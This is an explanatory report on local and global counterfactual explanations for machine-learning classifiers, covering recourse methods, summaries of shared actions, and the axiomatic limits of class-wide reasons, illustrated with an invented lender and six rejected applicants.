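# Global and local counterfactual explanations for machine-learning classifiers: what each summarises and how they are evaluated

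## What does a counterfactual explanation say about one decision?

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant who was refused with an income of £30,000 but would have received an offer with £45,000. The applicant can use this explanation without understanding how the model works, and the lender does not have to disclose how it works. This is a local counterfactual because it concerns one decision. A global counterfactual applies the same idea to many people at once by offering them a small set of changes.

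Wachter and colleagues wrote with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation in mind. They wanted an explanation to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change next time. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since come close to the same idea in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a credit-scoring case. The court held that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result, and that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficient explanation. American credit law requires less detail than a counterfactual, which has to give a direction and an amount. Creditors there must give the "principal reasons" for a refusal, but Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that a reason as bare as "length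 of residence" is enough.

### Classifiers, actions and costs

A classifier is a function f that takes an input and returns a class. The input describes a case as a list of values, one for each feature, such as income, debt or years in the job. When there are two classes, 1 denotes the wanted class (loan approved) and 0 the unwanted one. Inputs that receive a 0 are called affected inputs. The decision boundary is the line or surface where the classifier's output switches between 0 and 1.

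This report uses an invented lender as a running example. The lender looks at income, debt and savings, each in whole units, and approves an application if income is at least 5 and debt is at most 3, or if savings are at least 6. Six applicants, A to F, satisfied neither alternative and were rejected.

An action is a fixed set of feature changes, such as "savings up by 2". *GLANCE* (Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2024) writes a(x) for the new input produced by applying action a to input x. The action works for x if the classifier puts a(x) in the wanted class. Each action has a cost, a number for how large or hard the change is. For the lender, cost is the total number of units changed, so "income up by 1 and debt down by 1" has a cost of 2.

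The local problem is then:

minimise cost(a, x) over all actions a for which f(a(x)) = 1

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* uses the strict definition of a counterfactual, which is any input that the classifier assigns to the other class, and reserves "contrastive explanation" for the one that requires the smallest change. Most of the literature uses "counterfactual" in this narrower sense, because a rejected loan applicant learns little from hearing that someone with far more money and no debts would have been approved.

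For the lender, one can solve the problem by hand, comparing two routes to approval. The first is to raise income to at least 5 and lower debt to at most 3, so the total change is the income shortfall plus the excess debt. The second is to raise savings to at least 6, so the change is the savings shortfall. The local counterfactual is the route that requires the smaller total change.

| Applicant | Income, debt, savings | Cost through income and debt | Cost through savings | Local counterfactual | Cost |
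|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2, 1 | 1 | 5 | income +1 | 1 |
| B | 3, 3, 0 | 2 | 6 | income +2 | 2 |
| C | 6, 5, 1 | 2 | 5 | debt −2 | 2 |
| D | 5, 7, 4 | 4 | 2 | savings +2 | 2 |
| E | 2, 6, 5 | 6 | 1 | savings +1 | 1 |
| F | 4, 4, 2 | 2 | 4 | income +1, debt −1 | 2 |

The costs add up to 10, an average of 10/6 or 1.67 units per applicant.

### Searching a trained model

A neural network has no rule that fits on one line, so its counterfactuals call for a search. Wachter and colleagues turned the requirement that the decision change into a penalty. Given an original input x and a target score y′, they look for the new input x′ that solves

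min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f now returns a score rather than a bare class. The first term is the loss. It is large while the score of x′ is far from the target and vanishes when the two agree. The second term is the distance between the old input and the new one. The weight λ settles how much the loss counts against the distance: the search solves for x′, raises λ, and solves again until the score is close enough to the target. Because such a search can get stuck in a merely local minimum, Wachter and colleagues start it several times from random points and keep the best result.

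Everything then hangs on d. Their suggested default is

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

which adds up the change in each feature k after dividing it by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how widely its values spread in the data. A change of a given size therefore counts for less in a feature that varies a lot anyway. Adding absolute differences, instead of squaring them, also tends to leave most features untouched.

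An experiment in the same paper shows how much the choice of distance matters. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and score on the entrance exam (the LSAT). They then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, and race restricted to its two permitted values, the search produced a grade-point average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. With the MAD-weighted distance, grade-point averages stayed the same. The first student's above-average prediction would have been average with an LSAT score of 34 instead of 39. For two black students, the changes were a higher LSAT score and being white.

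That last result is evidence that the network's predictions for these students depend on race. But as Wachter and colleagues stress, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race played no part, because each counterfactual reveals only some of the ways the decision depends on the data.

Scaling features by their spread is convenient, but it doesn't measure effort. Barocas and colleagues imagine two lenders whose training data differ, so that a year in the job counts as much as $5,000 of income for one and $10,000 for the other. The same applicant could receive different explanations from the two, and neither scale would reflect how hard it is for that person to get a raise or wait another year. In the artificial example, D should add 2 units of savings. If a unit of debt counted for less than half a unit of savings, D should instead cut debt by 4 units, even though the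 lender's rule would be the same.

### What else a local counterfactual should be

Closeness alone turned out to be too weak a demand, and researchers have added others.

Sparsity concerns how few features the action changes. The sparsest action may not have the lowest cost. F's lowest-cost action changes two features and has a cost of 2, while the lowest-cost action on a single feature, savings +4, has a cost of 4. Papers score sparsity in opposite directions. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) counts the features changed, so lower is better, while *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) uses the share of features left unchanged, so higher is better.

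Plausibility is how closely the changed input resembles real data. Concern about it comes from image classifiers, where researchers already knew how to change the predicted label by altering an image so slightly that people barely notice. Such an "adversarial perturbation" is mathematically a closest counterfactual. It seems to work because the altered image lies just outside the range of real images, and so it explains little to a person. Methods differ a good deal in how they address this problem. According to *PAR* (2026), FACE estimates how densely the data lie around a candidate, LiCE uses the candidate's likelihood under a fitted probability model, and the popular DiCE has no explicit safeguard based on the data distribution.

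Actionability limits the changes to ones a person could make. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, give each person x a set A(x) of feasible actions and search only within it. Some features, such as age, cannot be changed, and others can change in only one direction, since a person can gain a doctorate but not lose it. If B could change only debt, no action would work, because B's debt is already low enough and the obstacle is income. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists this as a conflict between two desirable properties, since requiring actionable features can leave an explainer with no answer. For linear classifiers, the integer program of Ustun and colleagues either finds the easiest feasible action or proves that none exists. Such a proof is useful when a regulator asks whether a model leaves some people with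 no feasible way to change its decision.

Diversity is a property of several counterfactuals for the same input. One person can pay off a loan more easily than get a raise, another the reverse, and the lender seldom knows which. Mothilal and colleagues' method, DiCE, therefore searches for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ together, and minimises

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

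The first two terms resemble those of Wachter and colleagues, but DiCE improves on their squared loss by using a hinge loss, which drops to zero once the score is safely past the threshold. A squared loss keeps pulling the score towards 1, which leads to larger changes than approval requires. The third term rewards variety. K is a table of similarities between the counterfactuals, with entries 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)). For two counterfactuals with similarity s, its determinant det(K) equals 1 − s², which is zero if they are identical. Offering D "savings +2" and "savings +3" gives counterfactuals one unit apart, with a similarity of 1/2 and a determinant of 0.75. Offering "savings +2" and "debt −4" gives counterfactuals six units apart and a determinant of about 0.98.

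After generating counterfactuals, DiCE makes them sparser by resetting small changes in numerical features to their original values, as long as the counterfactual still changes the decision. In tests on four datasets, nearly all its counterfactuals were distinct and changed the decision, even when Mothilal and colleagues asked for ten at a time. They lay further from the original input than those of methods that aim only at closeness, as expected, because DiCE also aims for variety. The results can be odd if users don't limit which features may change. For a single woman of 22 with a high-school education, whom the classifier placed in the lower income class, one of DiCE's counterfactuals was a married man of 65 with a master's degree. To rule this out, users have to think to fix features in advance.

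### An explanation of the model is not yet advice

A counterfactual describes only what the classifier f returns for a different input, even when it is close, sparse and plausible and changes only features that a person can change. This differs from recourse, which is a person's ability to get the decision reversed by acting. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) write in *Algorithmic Recourse* that counterfactual explanations show people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there."

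In practice, changing one feature can change others, but the formula changes them one at a time. Suppose that A can earn one more unit only by taking a better-paid job in another town, and has to borrow 2 units for a car to get there. A's new input is (5, 4, 1), and the lender refuses again. The counterfactual is still correct, because the lender would have approved A with an income of 5 and everything else unchanged, but A could not reach that income without borrowing.

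Dependence between features can also make the advice needlessly demanding. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a lender approves applicants whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls $25,000 short, so the counterfactual asks for a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30 per cent of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, and the applicant qualifies with a salary of $85,000 and a balance of $28,000. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on only the features named in a counterfactual is in general guaranteed to produce the predicted result only if those features have no causal effect on other features. They propose searching instead for the least demanding intervention, using a causal model to calculate its effects on other features.

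Predicting what would happen if an applicant changed something requires a causal model, which few lenders have. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causation out because accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a layperson, and because one important use of counterfactuals, checking the lender's data for mistakes, doesn't require them. These are fair reasons for using counterfactuals without a causal model to describe a decision, but not for using them to recommend changes, and readers don't distinguish the two uses on their own.

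*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) reports two experiments with 364 people in all. Participants advised a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Some learned only that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for him. Others also read a counterfactual for each of nine factors, for instance that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. This group recommended acting on the factors more strongly, although it did not rate them as significantly better predictors of salary. A note explaining that the system had learned correlations, not causes, brought the recommendations back down to the level of the group without counterfactuals. Participants were advising an imaginary friend, not spending their own money, but the result suggests that a lender who sends out counterfactuals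 without such a note should expect people to take them as instructions.

A counterfactual can also go out of date before the applicant has acted on it. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) notes that existing methods assume a fixed model and a world that changes only through the applicant's own actions. Lenders routinely retrain their models, so an applicant who needs a year to reduce a debt may then be assessed by a different one. Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour even if the model has changed.

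If the lender's rule stays fixed and every feature can change freely, A's counterfactual explanation is exact: one more unit of income is enough, and no easier change would work. But it doesn't show whether the same raise would help B or F, or that applicants can also get a loan by increasing their savings, which is easier for D and E.

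## What does a global counterfactual summarise, and what does sharing actions cost?

A local counterfactual shows what one rejected applicant could change to be accepted. An auditor or developer checking a lender's model wants to know what the model requires of rejected applicants in general. A lender with ten thousand refusals could compute a local counterfactual for each, but Kavouras and colleagues point out that the collection would be useless as an explanation of the model because nobody could take it in.

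Reading a few local counterfactuals tells you little about how a model behaves overall. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2022), in *Global Counterfactual Explanations*, warn that a local counterfactual may suggest that a credit model has no gender or racial bias when it is biased across all applicants. If a rejected woman learns that a small raise would have been enough for her, she still doesn't know whether rejected women generally need larger raises than rejected men.

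Sometimes one organisation has to make the changes for many people. *Counterfactual Explanation Trees* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that uses a model to predict which employees will leave and wants to lower that risk. Raising one person's salary may mean changing the payroll system, which affects colleagues too. And if the company gives one salesperson over 35 a $12,000 raise but moves another to human resources, the second will want to know why, and the company will have no answer if it optimised each employee's action separately.

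A global counterfactual is a small set of actions, rules or directions shared by all affected inputs, though it need not work for every one. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* also studies global counterfactuals in a stricter sense, as reasons that hold for a whole class.

### The forms a shared answer can take

The simplest global counterfactual is a list of fixed actions. For the lender's rule (income ≥ 5 and debt ≤ 3, or savings ≥ 6), the list could be "savings +2" and "income +2, debt −2". Each applicant picks the lowest-cost action on the list that works. Kavouras and colleagues call this summary implicit because it leaves out who should use which action. An explicit summary divides the affected inputs by their features and assigns one action to each part. The result is a recourse summary, which suits an organisation that wants a policy for each subgroup.

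Rules are one way to write an explicit summary. In AReS, a method that Rawal and Lakkaraju introduced in 2020, each rule has an outer condition that describes a subgroup, an inner condition with the current values of some features, and a "then" part with their new values. For example, for applicants with a debt above 5, a rule could be "if savings are 4 or 5, then raise them to 6 or 7". Auditors can choose the outer conditions, for instance to compare the changes prescribed for men and women. But the rules may overlap or leave gaps, so some people get several actions and others none, which Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues (2026) criticise in *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning*.

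A decision tree avoids this. It uses a series of questions to sort each input into exactly one end point, or leaf, and each leaf has one action. For the lender, one question is enough to assign the two actions above. Applicants with savings of at least 4 (D and E) get "savings +2", and the rest (A, B, C and F) get "income +2, debt −2".

A direction fixes only the ratio between the feature changes. *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) writes the new input as x + kδ, where δ is the shared direction and k is the distance, which differs from input to input. If the lender's applicants all increase their savings, E has to add 1 unit and B has to add 6, and the average across all applicants is 3.83. A fixed savings action that worked for everyone would require each of them to add 6 units.

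Researchers disagree about whether a direction is as easy to read as an action. Ley and colleagues think that people can interpret a range of distances much more easily than a range of directions. Kavouras and colleagues reply that a direction has no end point, so applicants don't learn how far they have to go. Turning a direction into fixed actions takes one action for each distinct distance. The lender would need five, since A and C both need "savings +5", but GLOBE-CE needed 545 on average for a logistic regression on the Adult income dataset. The objection is strong if applicants are to follow the summary, but weaker for an auditor, who may want to know how the distances vary.

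Group-wise counterfactuals fall between local and global ones. Each gives a single action for a subgroup, such as "income +1, debt −2" for C and F, and doesn't indicate whether it would work for anyone else. *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (2024) describes them as a way to analyse a model globally and check whether it treats subgroups fairly. A recourse summary combines several group-wise counterfactuals.

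### The formal problem

Kavouras and colleagues define the problem for lists of actions. Let X be the set of affected inputs and G a set of actions. The recourse cost of an input x is the cost of the cheapest action in G that works for it:

rc(G, x) = min { cost(a, x) : a ∈ G and f(a(x)) = 1 }

Let X_G be the affected inputs for which at least one action in G works. Then

coverage(G) = |X_G| / |X|

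average cost(G) = (1/|X_G|) Σ rc(G, x), summed over the inputs x in X_G

size(G) = the number of actions in G

and the task is to

minimise ( −coverage(G), average cost(G) ) subject to size(G) ≤ s

The minus sign is there because higher coverage is better. The limit s keeps the list short enough to read, and Kavouras and colleagues set it to 4 in their main experiments. With two objectives, there is usually no single best set of actions. The solution is a Pareto front, which consists of the sets whose coverage can't be raised without raising the average cost, and whose average cost can't be lowered without losing coverage.

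The average leaves out everyone whom no action helps, so it can rise when the list of actions improves. Suppose the lender's list contains only "savings +1", which works only for E, so the average cost is 1. Adding "income +2" also helps A and B, at a cost of 2 each, and raises the average to 1.67, although nobody is worse off. By contrast, adding "income +1" to a list that contains only "income +2" leaves coverage unchanged and lowers the average from 2 to 1.5, because A now has a lower-cost action.

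*Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (2023) defines recourse cost differently, assigning a set maximum cost to anyone whom no action helps. If that maximum is 10, the average over all six applicants is 8.5 with "savings +1" alone and 5.83 when "income +2" is added. Under this definition, adding an action to the list can never raise the average. However, the maximum is arbitrary, and the average depends heavily on it.

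### What the lender's applicants pay for sharing

When the lender's six applicants must all share one fixed action, covering more of them requires a higher-cost action. The table gives a best action at each cost, though in some rows other actions do equally well.

| Cost | Action | Works for | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | savings +1 | E | 1/6 |
| 2 | income +2 | A, B | 2/6 |
| 3 | income +1, debt −2 | A, C, F | 3/6 |
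| 4 | income +2, debt −2 | A, B, C, F | 4/6 |
| 5 | savings +5 | A, C, D, E, F | 5/6 |
| 6 | savings +6 | all six | 6/6 |

None of these rows is better than another on both measures, so together they form the Pareto front for s = 1. Coverage also doesn't show which individuals an action helps. For example, B can use the action in the fourth row but not the higher-cost one in the fifth.

Ley and colleagues observe in *GLOBE-CE* that a single fixed action with full coverage costs every input as much as the furthest one needs. This is true if all inputs have to move in the same direction, as in the savings example, where B is furthest away. If they have to move in different directions, a shared action can cost more. No applicant's local counterfactual costs more than 2, but an action that works for all six costs 6, because some applicants lack income, some have too much debt and others are only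 just short of the savings threshold.

Many methods combine coverage and cost into one score. Kanamori and colleagues add the average cost to γ times the share of failures, where γ is a chosen weight. For the lender's single action, each extra unit of cost reduces the share of failures by 1/6. If γ is below 6, the lowest-cost action in the table has the lowest, and so best, score. If γ is above 6, "savings +6" does. None of the four actions in between ever has the best score alone, although a lender might reasonably prefer one of them. Kavouras and colleagues object to such sums because the measures have no common unit. Chatzis and colleagues compute the whole front for decision trees up to a given depth and let the user choose from it.

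Allowing more actions greatly reduces the average cost of full coverage. In the next table, every applicant takes the lowest-cost action that works for them, and each row shows the set of actions with the lowest possible average cost for its size.

| Size | Actions and who uses them | Total cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | savings +6 (all six) | 36 | 6.00 |
| 2 | income +2, debt −2 (A, B, C, F); savings +2 (D, E) | 20 | 3.33 |
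| 3 | income +2 (A, B); income +1, debt −2 (C, F); savings +2 (D, E) | 14 | 2.33 |
| 4 | income +2 (A, B); debt −2 (C); income +1, debt −1 (F); savings +2 (D, E) | 12 | 2.00 |
| 5 | as for size 4, but A uses income +1 | 11 | 1.83 |
| 6 | everyone's local counterfactual | 10 | 1.67 |

Going from one action to two saves 2.67 units per applicant, but going from five to six saves only 0.17. Three or four actions look like a sensible compromise here.

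The averages hide how unevenly the extra change is spread across applicants. With two actions, D changes no more than with a local counterfactual, while A has to change 4 units instead of 1. If the lender sends the summary to applicants as advice, A would be much better off with a local counterfactual. An auditor doesn't have to carry out the actions, so for an auditor the extra change means a less precise summary.

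That loss can still mislead an auditor who uses the two-action summary to look for recourse bias, a difference between groups in how costly it is to reverse an unwanted decision. In the summary, the actions cost 4 for each applicant with low savings (A, B, C and F) and 2 for each with higher savings (D and E), so the model seems to require twice as much of the first group. The two groups' local counterfactuals cost 1.75 and 1.5 on average, which is nearly the same. Most of the apparent gap arises because the four low savers have different obstacles and their shared action has to remove every obstacle. Ley and colleagues argue in *GLOBE-CE* that a comparison between groups is reliable only with maximum coverage and minimum cost. The two-action summary has full coverage and the lowest cost possible for its size, but the comparison is still misleading. The auditor would do better to compare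 burdens by averaging the local costs within each group, and to use the summary to find out which changes the model requires.

### Why a few local answers may not be enough

Computing everyone's local counterfactual and keeping the few that work for the most people can miss the lowest-cost action that works for everyone. Kavouras and colleagues show this in a figure with two affected inputs, x₁ and x₂. Action a₁ is the lowest-cost action that works for x₁, and a₂ is the lowest-cost action that works for x₂, but neither works for both. The lowest-cost action that works for both, a₃, is locally best for neither input, so a search among the local counterfactuals would never find it. Someone who cares more about cost could choose a₂ and accept a coverage of one half.

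The lender's applicants B and C are in the same position. B's local counterfactual is "income +2" and C's is "debt −2". Neither change works for the other applicant, and the smallest single action that works for both is "income +2, debt −2".

For the six applicants, the shortcut of choosing only from local counterfactuals does badly when the list has to be short. The best single local counterfactual works for two applicants, the best pair for four and the best three for five, so covering all six takes four. Without this restriction, one action can cover everyone, and three can do so at an average cost of 2.33. Those three include "income +1, debt −2", which is not the local counterfactual for any applicant. With four or more actions, the restriction makes no difference in this example.

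Searching more widely is hard, though. Kavouras and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. It is NP-hard even if cost is ignored and the algorithm is given every allowed action and the model's output for each input after each action. Each action corresponds to the set of inputs it works for, so choosing the s actions with the highest coverage is the same as choosing s sets that together contain the most elements, a problem long known to be NP-hard. With 1,000 candidate actions, there are about 41 billion ways to choose four. In practice, the model is usually a black box and there may be infinitely many possible actions, so an algorithm also has to decide which candidates to consider.

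If only coverage matters, it is reasonable to build the list by repeatedly adding the action that helps the most new people. As the list grows, the number of new people any remaining action would help can never increase, so early choices capture much of the benefit. Average cost doesn't follow this pattern, as the "savings +1" example showed, and an algorithm that chooses only the best next action can end up far from the best balance between coverage and cost.

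### One action for everyone, or more subgroups?

Kanamori and colleagues prove two propositions about assigning actions to groups, which Chatzis and colleagues restate. The first is that a single action for the whole affected population can have an arbitrarily high cost if some inputs lie far from the decision boundary. The lender's savings rule prevents this, because "savings +6" works for anyone who isn't overdrawn. Without that rule, one outlier could make the shared action absurd for most applicants. For example, adding a seventh applicant with a debt of 50 would make the shared action "debt −47", even for A, who owes 2 and lacks only one unit of income.

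According to the second proposition, adding subgroups can improve cost and the number of failures but never worsen them, because after splitting a subgroup in two, one can always give both halves the action that the whole subgroup had. The rise in average cost from 1 to 1.67 in the earlier example is consistent with this, because Kanamori and colleagues count the cost of every assigned action and every failure, while the average of Kavouras and colleagues leaves out the people whom no action helps. The proposition is also about the best summary available, and a poor search may still return a worse one when more subgroups are allowed.

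Taken alone, the second proposition would favour a separate subgroup for each person, which would bring back the unreadable collection of local answers. Something other than cost and coverage must therefore limit the splitting. Kanamori and colleagues add a penalty for each leaf of the tree, and Chatzis and colleagues cap the number of leaves and the depth.

The benefit of a split also depends on the features that define it. Splitting on savings gave an average cost of 3.33 with two actions. Suppose an auditor wants to compare income groups and allows only one split, on income. The best tree then separates applicants with an income of at most 4 (A, B, E and F) from C and D. The first group gets "income +2, debt −1, savings +1", although E needs only the savings change and the others need only the income and debt changes. C and D get "debt −4". The cost is 4 for every applicant. If applicants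 could choose from a list instead, the auditor could return to the two lower-cost actions, but would no longer have a single action to report for each income group.

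## When does a counterfactual that holds for a whole class exist?

A shared action can be useful even if it fails for a few applicants. Amgoud and Cooper apply a stricter standard in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, where a global counterfactual must hold for every possible input in a class. They work out which properties such an explanation can have, and prove that no method can satisfy certain combinations of reasonable-looking properties.

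This setting has finitely many features, each with finitely many values. An explanation is a set of feature values, such as "income high, debt low", with no cost attached. An explainer is any method that takes a classifier and an input and returns zero or more explanations.

### Necessary and sufficient reasons

A necessary reason consists of the input's values whose absence would change the decision, and a sufficient reason consists of values whose presence would change it. "Necessary" here means necessary for the current decision, not a change that everyone has to make to get a different decision.

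Amgoud and Cooper use the example of a classifier that chooses where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity.

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

Amgoud and Cooper call a value core to a class if every input in the class has it, and a global necessary reason is any non-empty set of core values. The classifier predicts the beach only on hot days, so "hot" is a global necessary reason for the beach. The other two classes have none, because no value is common to all their inputs. The mountain inputs are "mild, climbing" and "freezing, skiing", and the four cinema inputs include two temperatures and all three activities.

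A local necessary reason concerns a single input, and the values outside the reason stay fixed. For "mild, climbing", which leads to the mountain, "mild" is such a reason because a climber goes to the beach if it is hot and to the cinema if it is freezing. "Climbing" is another. The two together are not a local necessary reason, because changing both can produce "freezing, skiing", which also leads to the mountain. "Freezing, reading" has no local necessary reason, because whichever values one replaces, some replacement still leads to the cinema.

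A global sufficient reason against a class is a set of values that no input in the class has together. "Hot" rules out the mountain and the cinema, "reading" rules out the mountain, and "mild" and "freezing" each rule out the beach.

Local sufficient reasons contain only values that the input doesn't already have. Like a global reason, a sceptical one is guaranteed to work whatever the other features are. A credulous one only has to work for the given input, with its other features unchanged. For "freezing, reading", the value "skiing" is a credulous reason because replacing "reading" with it leads to the mountain. It isn't a sceptical reason, since a skier still goes to the cinema on a mild day.

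### Nine axioms and five types

The axioms are properties that one might want an explainer to have for every classifier and every input.

| Axiom | What the explainer has to do |
|---|---|
| Success | return at least one explanation |
| Non-Triviality | never return an empty explanation |
| Equivalence | give all inputs in the same class the same explanations |
| Feasibility | use only values that the input has |
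| Coreness | use only values that every input in the class has |
| Sceptical Validity | name values of the input such that replacing all of them, in any way, changes the class if the rest stays fixed |
| Novelty | use only values that the input lacks |
| Strong Validity | name values that no input in the same class has together |
| Weak Validity | name values that change the class when put into this input |

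Each type of reason corresponds exactly to one or two axioms. For instance, an explainer satisfies Coreness and Non-Triviality if and only if everything it returns is a global necessary reason.

| Type | Axioms | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Coreness, Non-Triviality | no |
| Local necessary | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | no |
| Global sufficient | Strong Validity | yes |
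| Sceptical local sufficient | Novelty, Strong Validity | no |
| Credulous local sufficient | Novelty, Weak Validity | yes |

Global sufficient reasons always exist, but only because a complete description of any input in another class counts as one. Of the eight global sufficient reasons against the beach, six are complete descriptions, such as "mild, reading", which add nothing to the other two, "mild" and "freezing". Amgoud and Cooper argue that necessary reasons suit people better because a single one, "hot", can replace all eight, but without the redundant ones it would replace only two. They base the argument on research showing that people like short explanations, and did not test their own types of explanation on anyone.

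A class may have no short global sufficient reason. For example, a classifier with two yes/no features might return 1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. One feature alone never determines the class, so only complete descriptions of inputs are sufficient, and a list of them is just a list of the inputs in the other class.

### The lender in high and low values

Suppose the lender records only whether each feature is high or low, using its own thresholds. Income counts as high at 5 or above, debt at 4 or above, and savings at 6 or above. The lender approves applicants who have either both high income and low debt, or high savings.

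This leaves eight possible applicants, and the lender rejects three of them. All three have low savings, but they differ in income and debt. "Savings low" is therefore the only global necessary reason for rejection. A can still get a loan by earning more, without saving anything. The reason guarantees only that the lender rejects nobody with high savings.

There are two minimal global sufficient reasons against rejection, "savings high" and "income high, debt low". Every other global sufficient reason contains one of these and adds unnecessary values.

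Approval has no global necessary reason, because the lender's two routes to a loan have no feature value in common. The lender approves an applicant with high income, low debt and low savings, and also one with low income, high debt and high savings.

### Why no explainer can have everything

Amgoud and Cooper list seven sets of axioms and show that no explainer can satisfy all the axioms in any one set. The proofs about global explanations all use a class whose members have too little in common.

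Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness conflict when a class has no core value, as with the mountain, the cinema or the lender's approvals. Success requires an explanation and Coreness allows only core values, so the explanation must be empty, which Non-Triviality forbids. A method that returns only global necessary reasons therefore returns nothing for such a class.

Equivalence requires the same explanation for every input in a class without insisting on core values, but Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty also conflict. Amgoud and Cooper prove this with the classifier that checks whether two yes/no features are equal. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both in class 1, so they must get the same explanation. Novelty excludes every value that either input has, and together they have every possible value, so again only the empty explanation is left.

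The lender's two opposite approved applicants create the same problem. If the lender wanted to tell all approved applicants what would have led to a rejection, no single explanation could use only values that are new to both of these applicants. Replacing Novelty with Feasibility doesn't help, because the explanation could then use only values that both applicants have, and they have none in common.

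An explainer that always gives a whole class the same non-empty answer must therefore, for some classifiers, combine values that a member of the class already has with new ones. Global sufficient reasons do this. For example, "income high, debt low" includes a high income, which C already has.

The theorems rule out a method that finds a good class-wide answer for every class of every classifier, but such an answer can still exist in a particular case. For example, "savings high" is new to every applicant the lender rejects and works for all of them.

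A related conflict between Success, Novelty and Strong Validity explains why sceptical local reasons may not exist. The approved applicant with low income, high debt and high savings would be rejected if their savings were low, but only because their income is already low and their debt already high. Low savings alone do not guarantee rejection for everyone, and the values that would complete the guarantee, low income and high debt, are not new for this applicant.

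### What a local explanation leaves out

Removing the values that the input already has from a global sufficient reason leaves a credulous local reason. Amgoud and Cooper prove that every credulous reason arises in this way.

| Applicants | Income, debt, savings | What remains of "income high, debt low" | What remains of "savings high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | low, low, low | income high | savings high |
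| C, D | high, high, low | debt low | savings high |
| E, F | low, high, low | income high, debt low | savings high |

One global reason thus appears as three different local explanations. The global reason also shows that debt has to stay low, which A's local explanation does not. When A borrowed for a car to take a better-paid job, the lender refused again, and the global reason would have shown why.

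The proof that every credulous reason has a corresponding global one again relies on complete descriptions. If changing some of an input's values puts it in another class, the complete description of the changed input is a global sufficient reason, and removing the values it shares with the original input leaves just the change. So the theorem does not guarantee that the global reason corresponding to a local explanation is short or applies to any other input.

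According to Amgoud and Cooper, nearly all existing local methods, including DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues, produce credulous sufficient reasons. The methods differ in how they rank the candidates, for example by distance or by the number of features changed. Amgoud and Cooper name only one notable earlier work on global counterfactuals, a 2022 paper by Amgoud and Jonathan Ben-Naim whose explainers return global necessary reasons. This is fair only in their strict sense of "global". Summaries made of shared actions, such as those of AReS, are also global in a looser sense, but they offer no guarantee for untested inputs.

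Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, base a method on the link between the levels. They first look for a minimal set of features to change and new values that lead to another class. Then they go through the unchanged features and drop the restriction on each one that can take any value without affecting the new class. For A, the change is a high income. Savings can then vary freely but debt cannot, so the result is "income high while debt stays low, whatever the savings". The changed and kept values together form a global sufficient reason. The method needs no distance function and also works for features with infinitely many values.

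Such a guarantee can be long. Ignatiev and colleagues explained 3,755 predictions on 21 datasets averaging 27 features. For models that combine many decision trees, an explanation changed about 2 features and kept 8 fixed on average, while 58 per cent of the features were free to vary. For small neural networks, about as few features changed, but 21 had to stay fixed. In 22 per cent of cases no feature was free, so the guarantee covered only the changed input. Choosing new values further from the decision boundary reduced this share to 12 per cent. Even an exact reason is of little use to people as a summary if it has more than twenty conditions.

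### How hard it is to check and find a reason

Amgoud and Cooper also study how much computation each type requires. In the basic case, all features are yes/no and the classifier is a known logical formula. "Linear" in the table means computation time grows in proportion to the number of features.

| Type | Checking a proposed reason | Finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | co-NP-complete | NP-hard |
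| Local necessary | linear | NP-hard |
| Global sufficient | co-NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Sceptical local sufficient | co-NP-complete | linear |
| Credulous local sufficient | linear | NP-hard |

Checking a credulous reason takes one run of the classifier on the changed input. A global reason is harder to check because one must rule out every counterexample, and 30 yes/no features give over a billion possible inputs. Like other co-NP-complete problems, this one has easily proved "no" answers, but no known algorithm confirms every "yes" efficiently. Checking that a credulous reason is the closest one, or the one with the fewest changes, is also co-NP-complete.

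When all features are yes/no, a sceptical local reason is easy to find by reversing every feature of the input and checking whether the class changes. If it does, the completely reversed input is a sceptical reason, and if not, none exists. Such a reason is useless as advice, since the applicant would have to change every feature. When features can take more than two values, finding a sceptical reason becomes NP-hard, and checking a local necessary reason becomes co-NP-complete.

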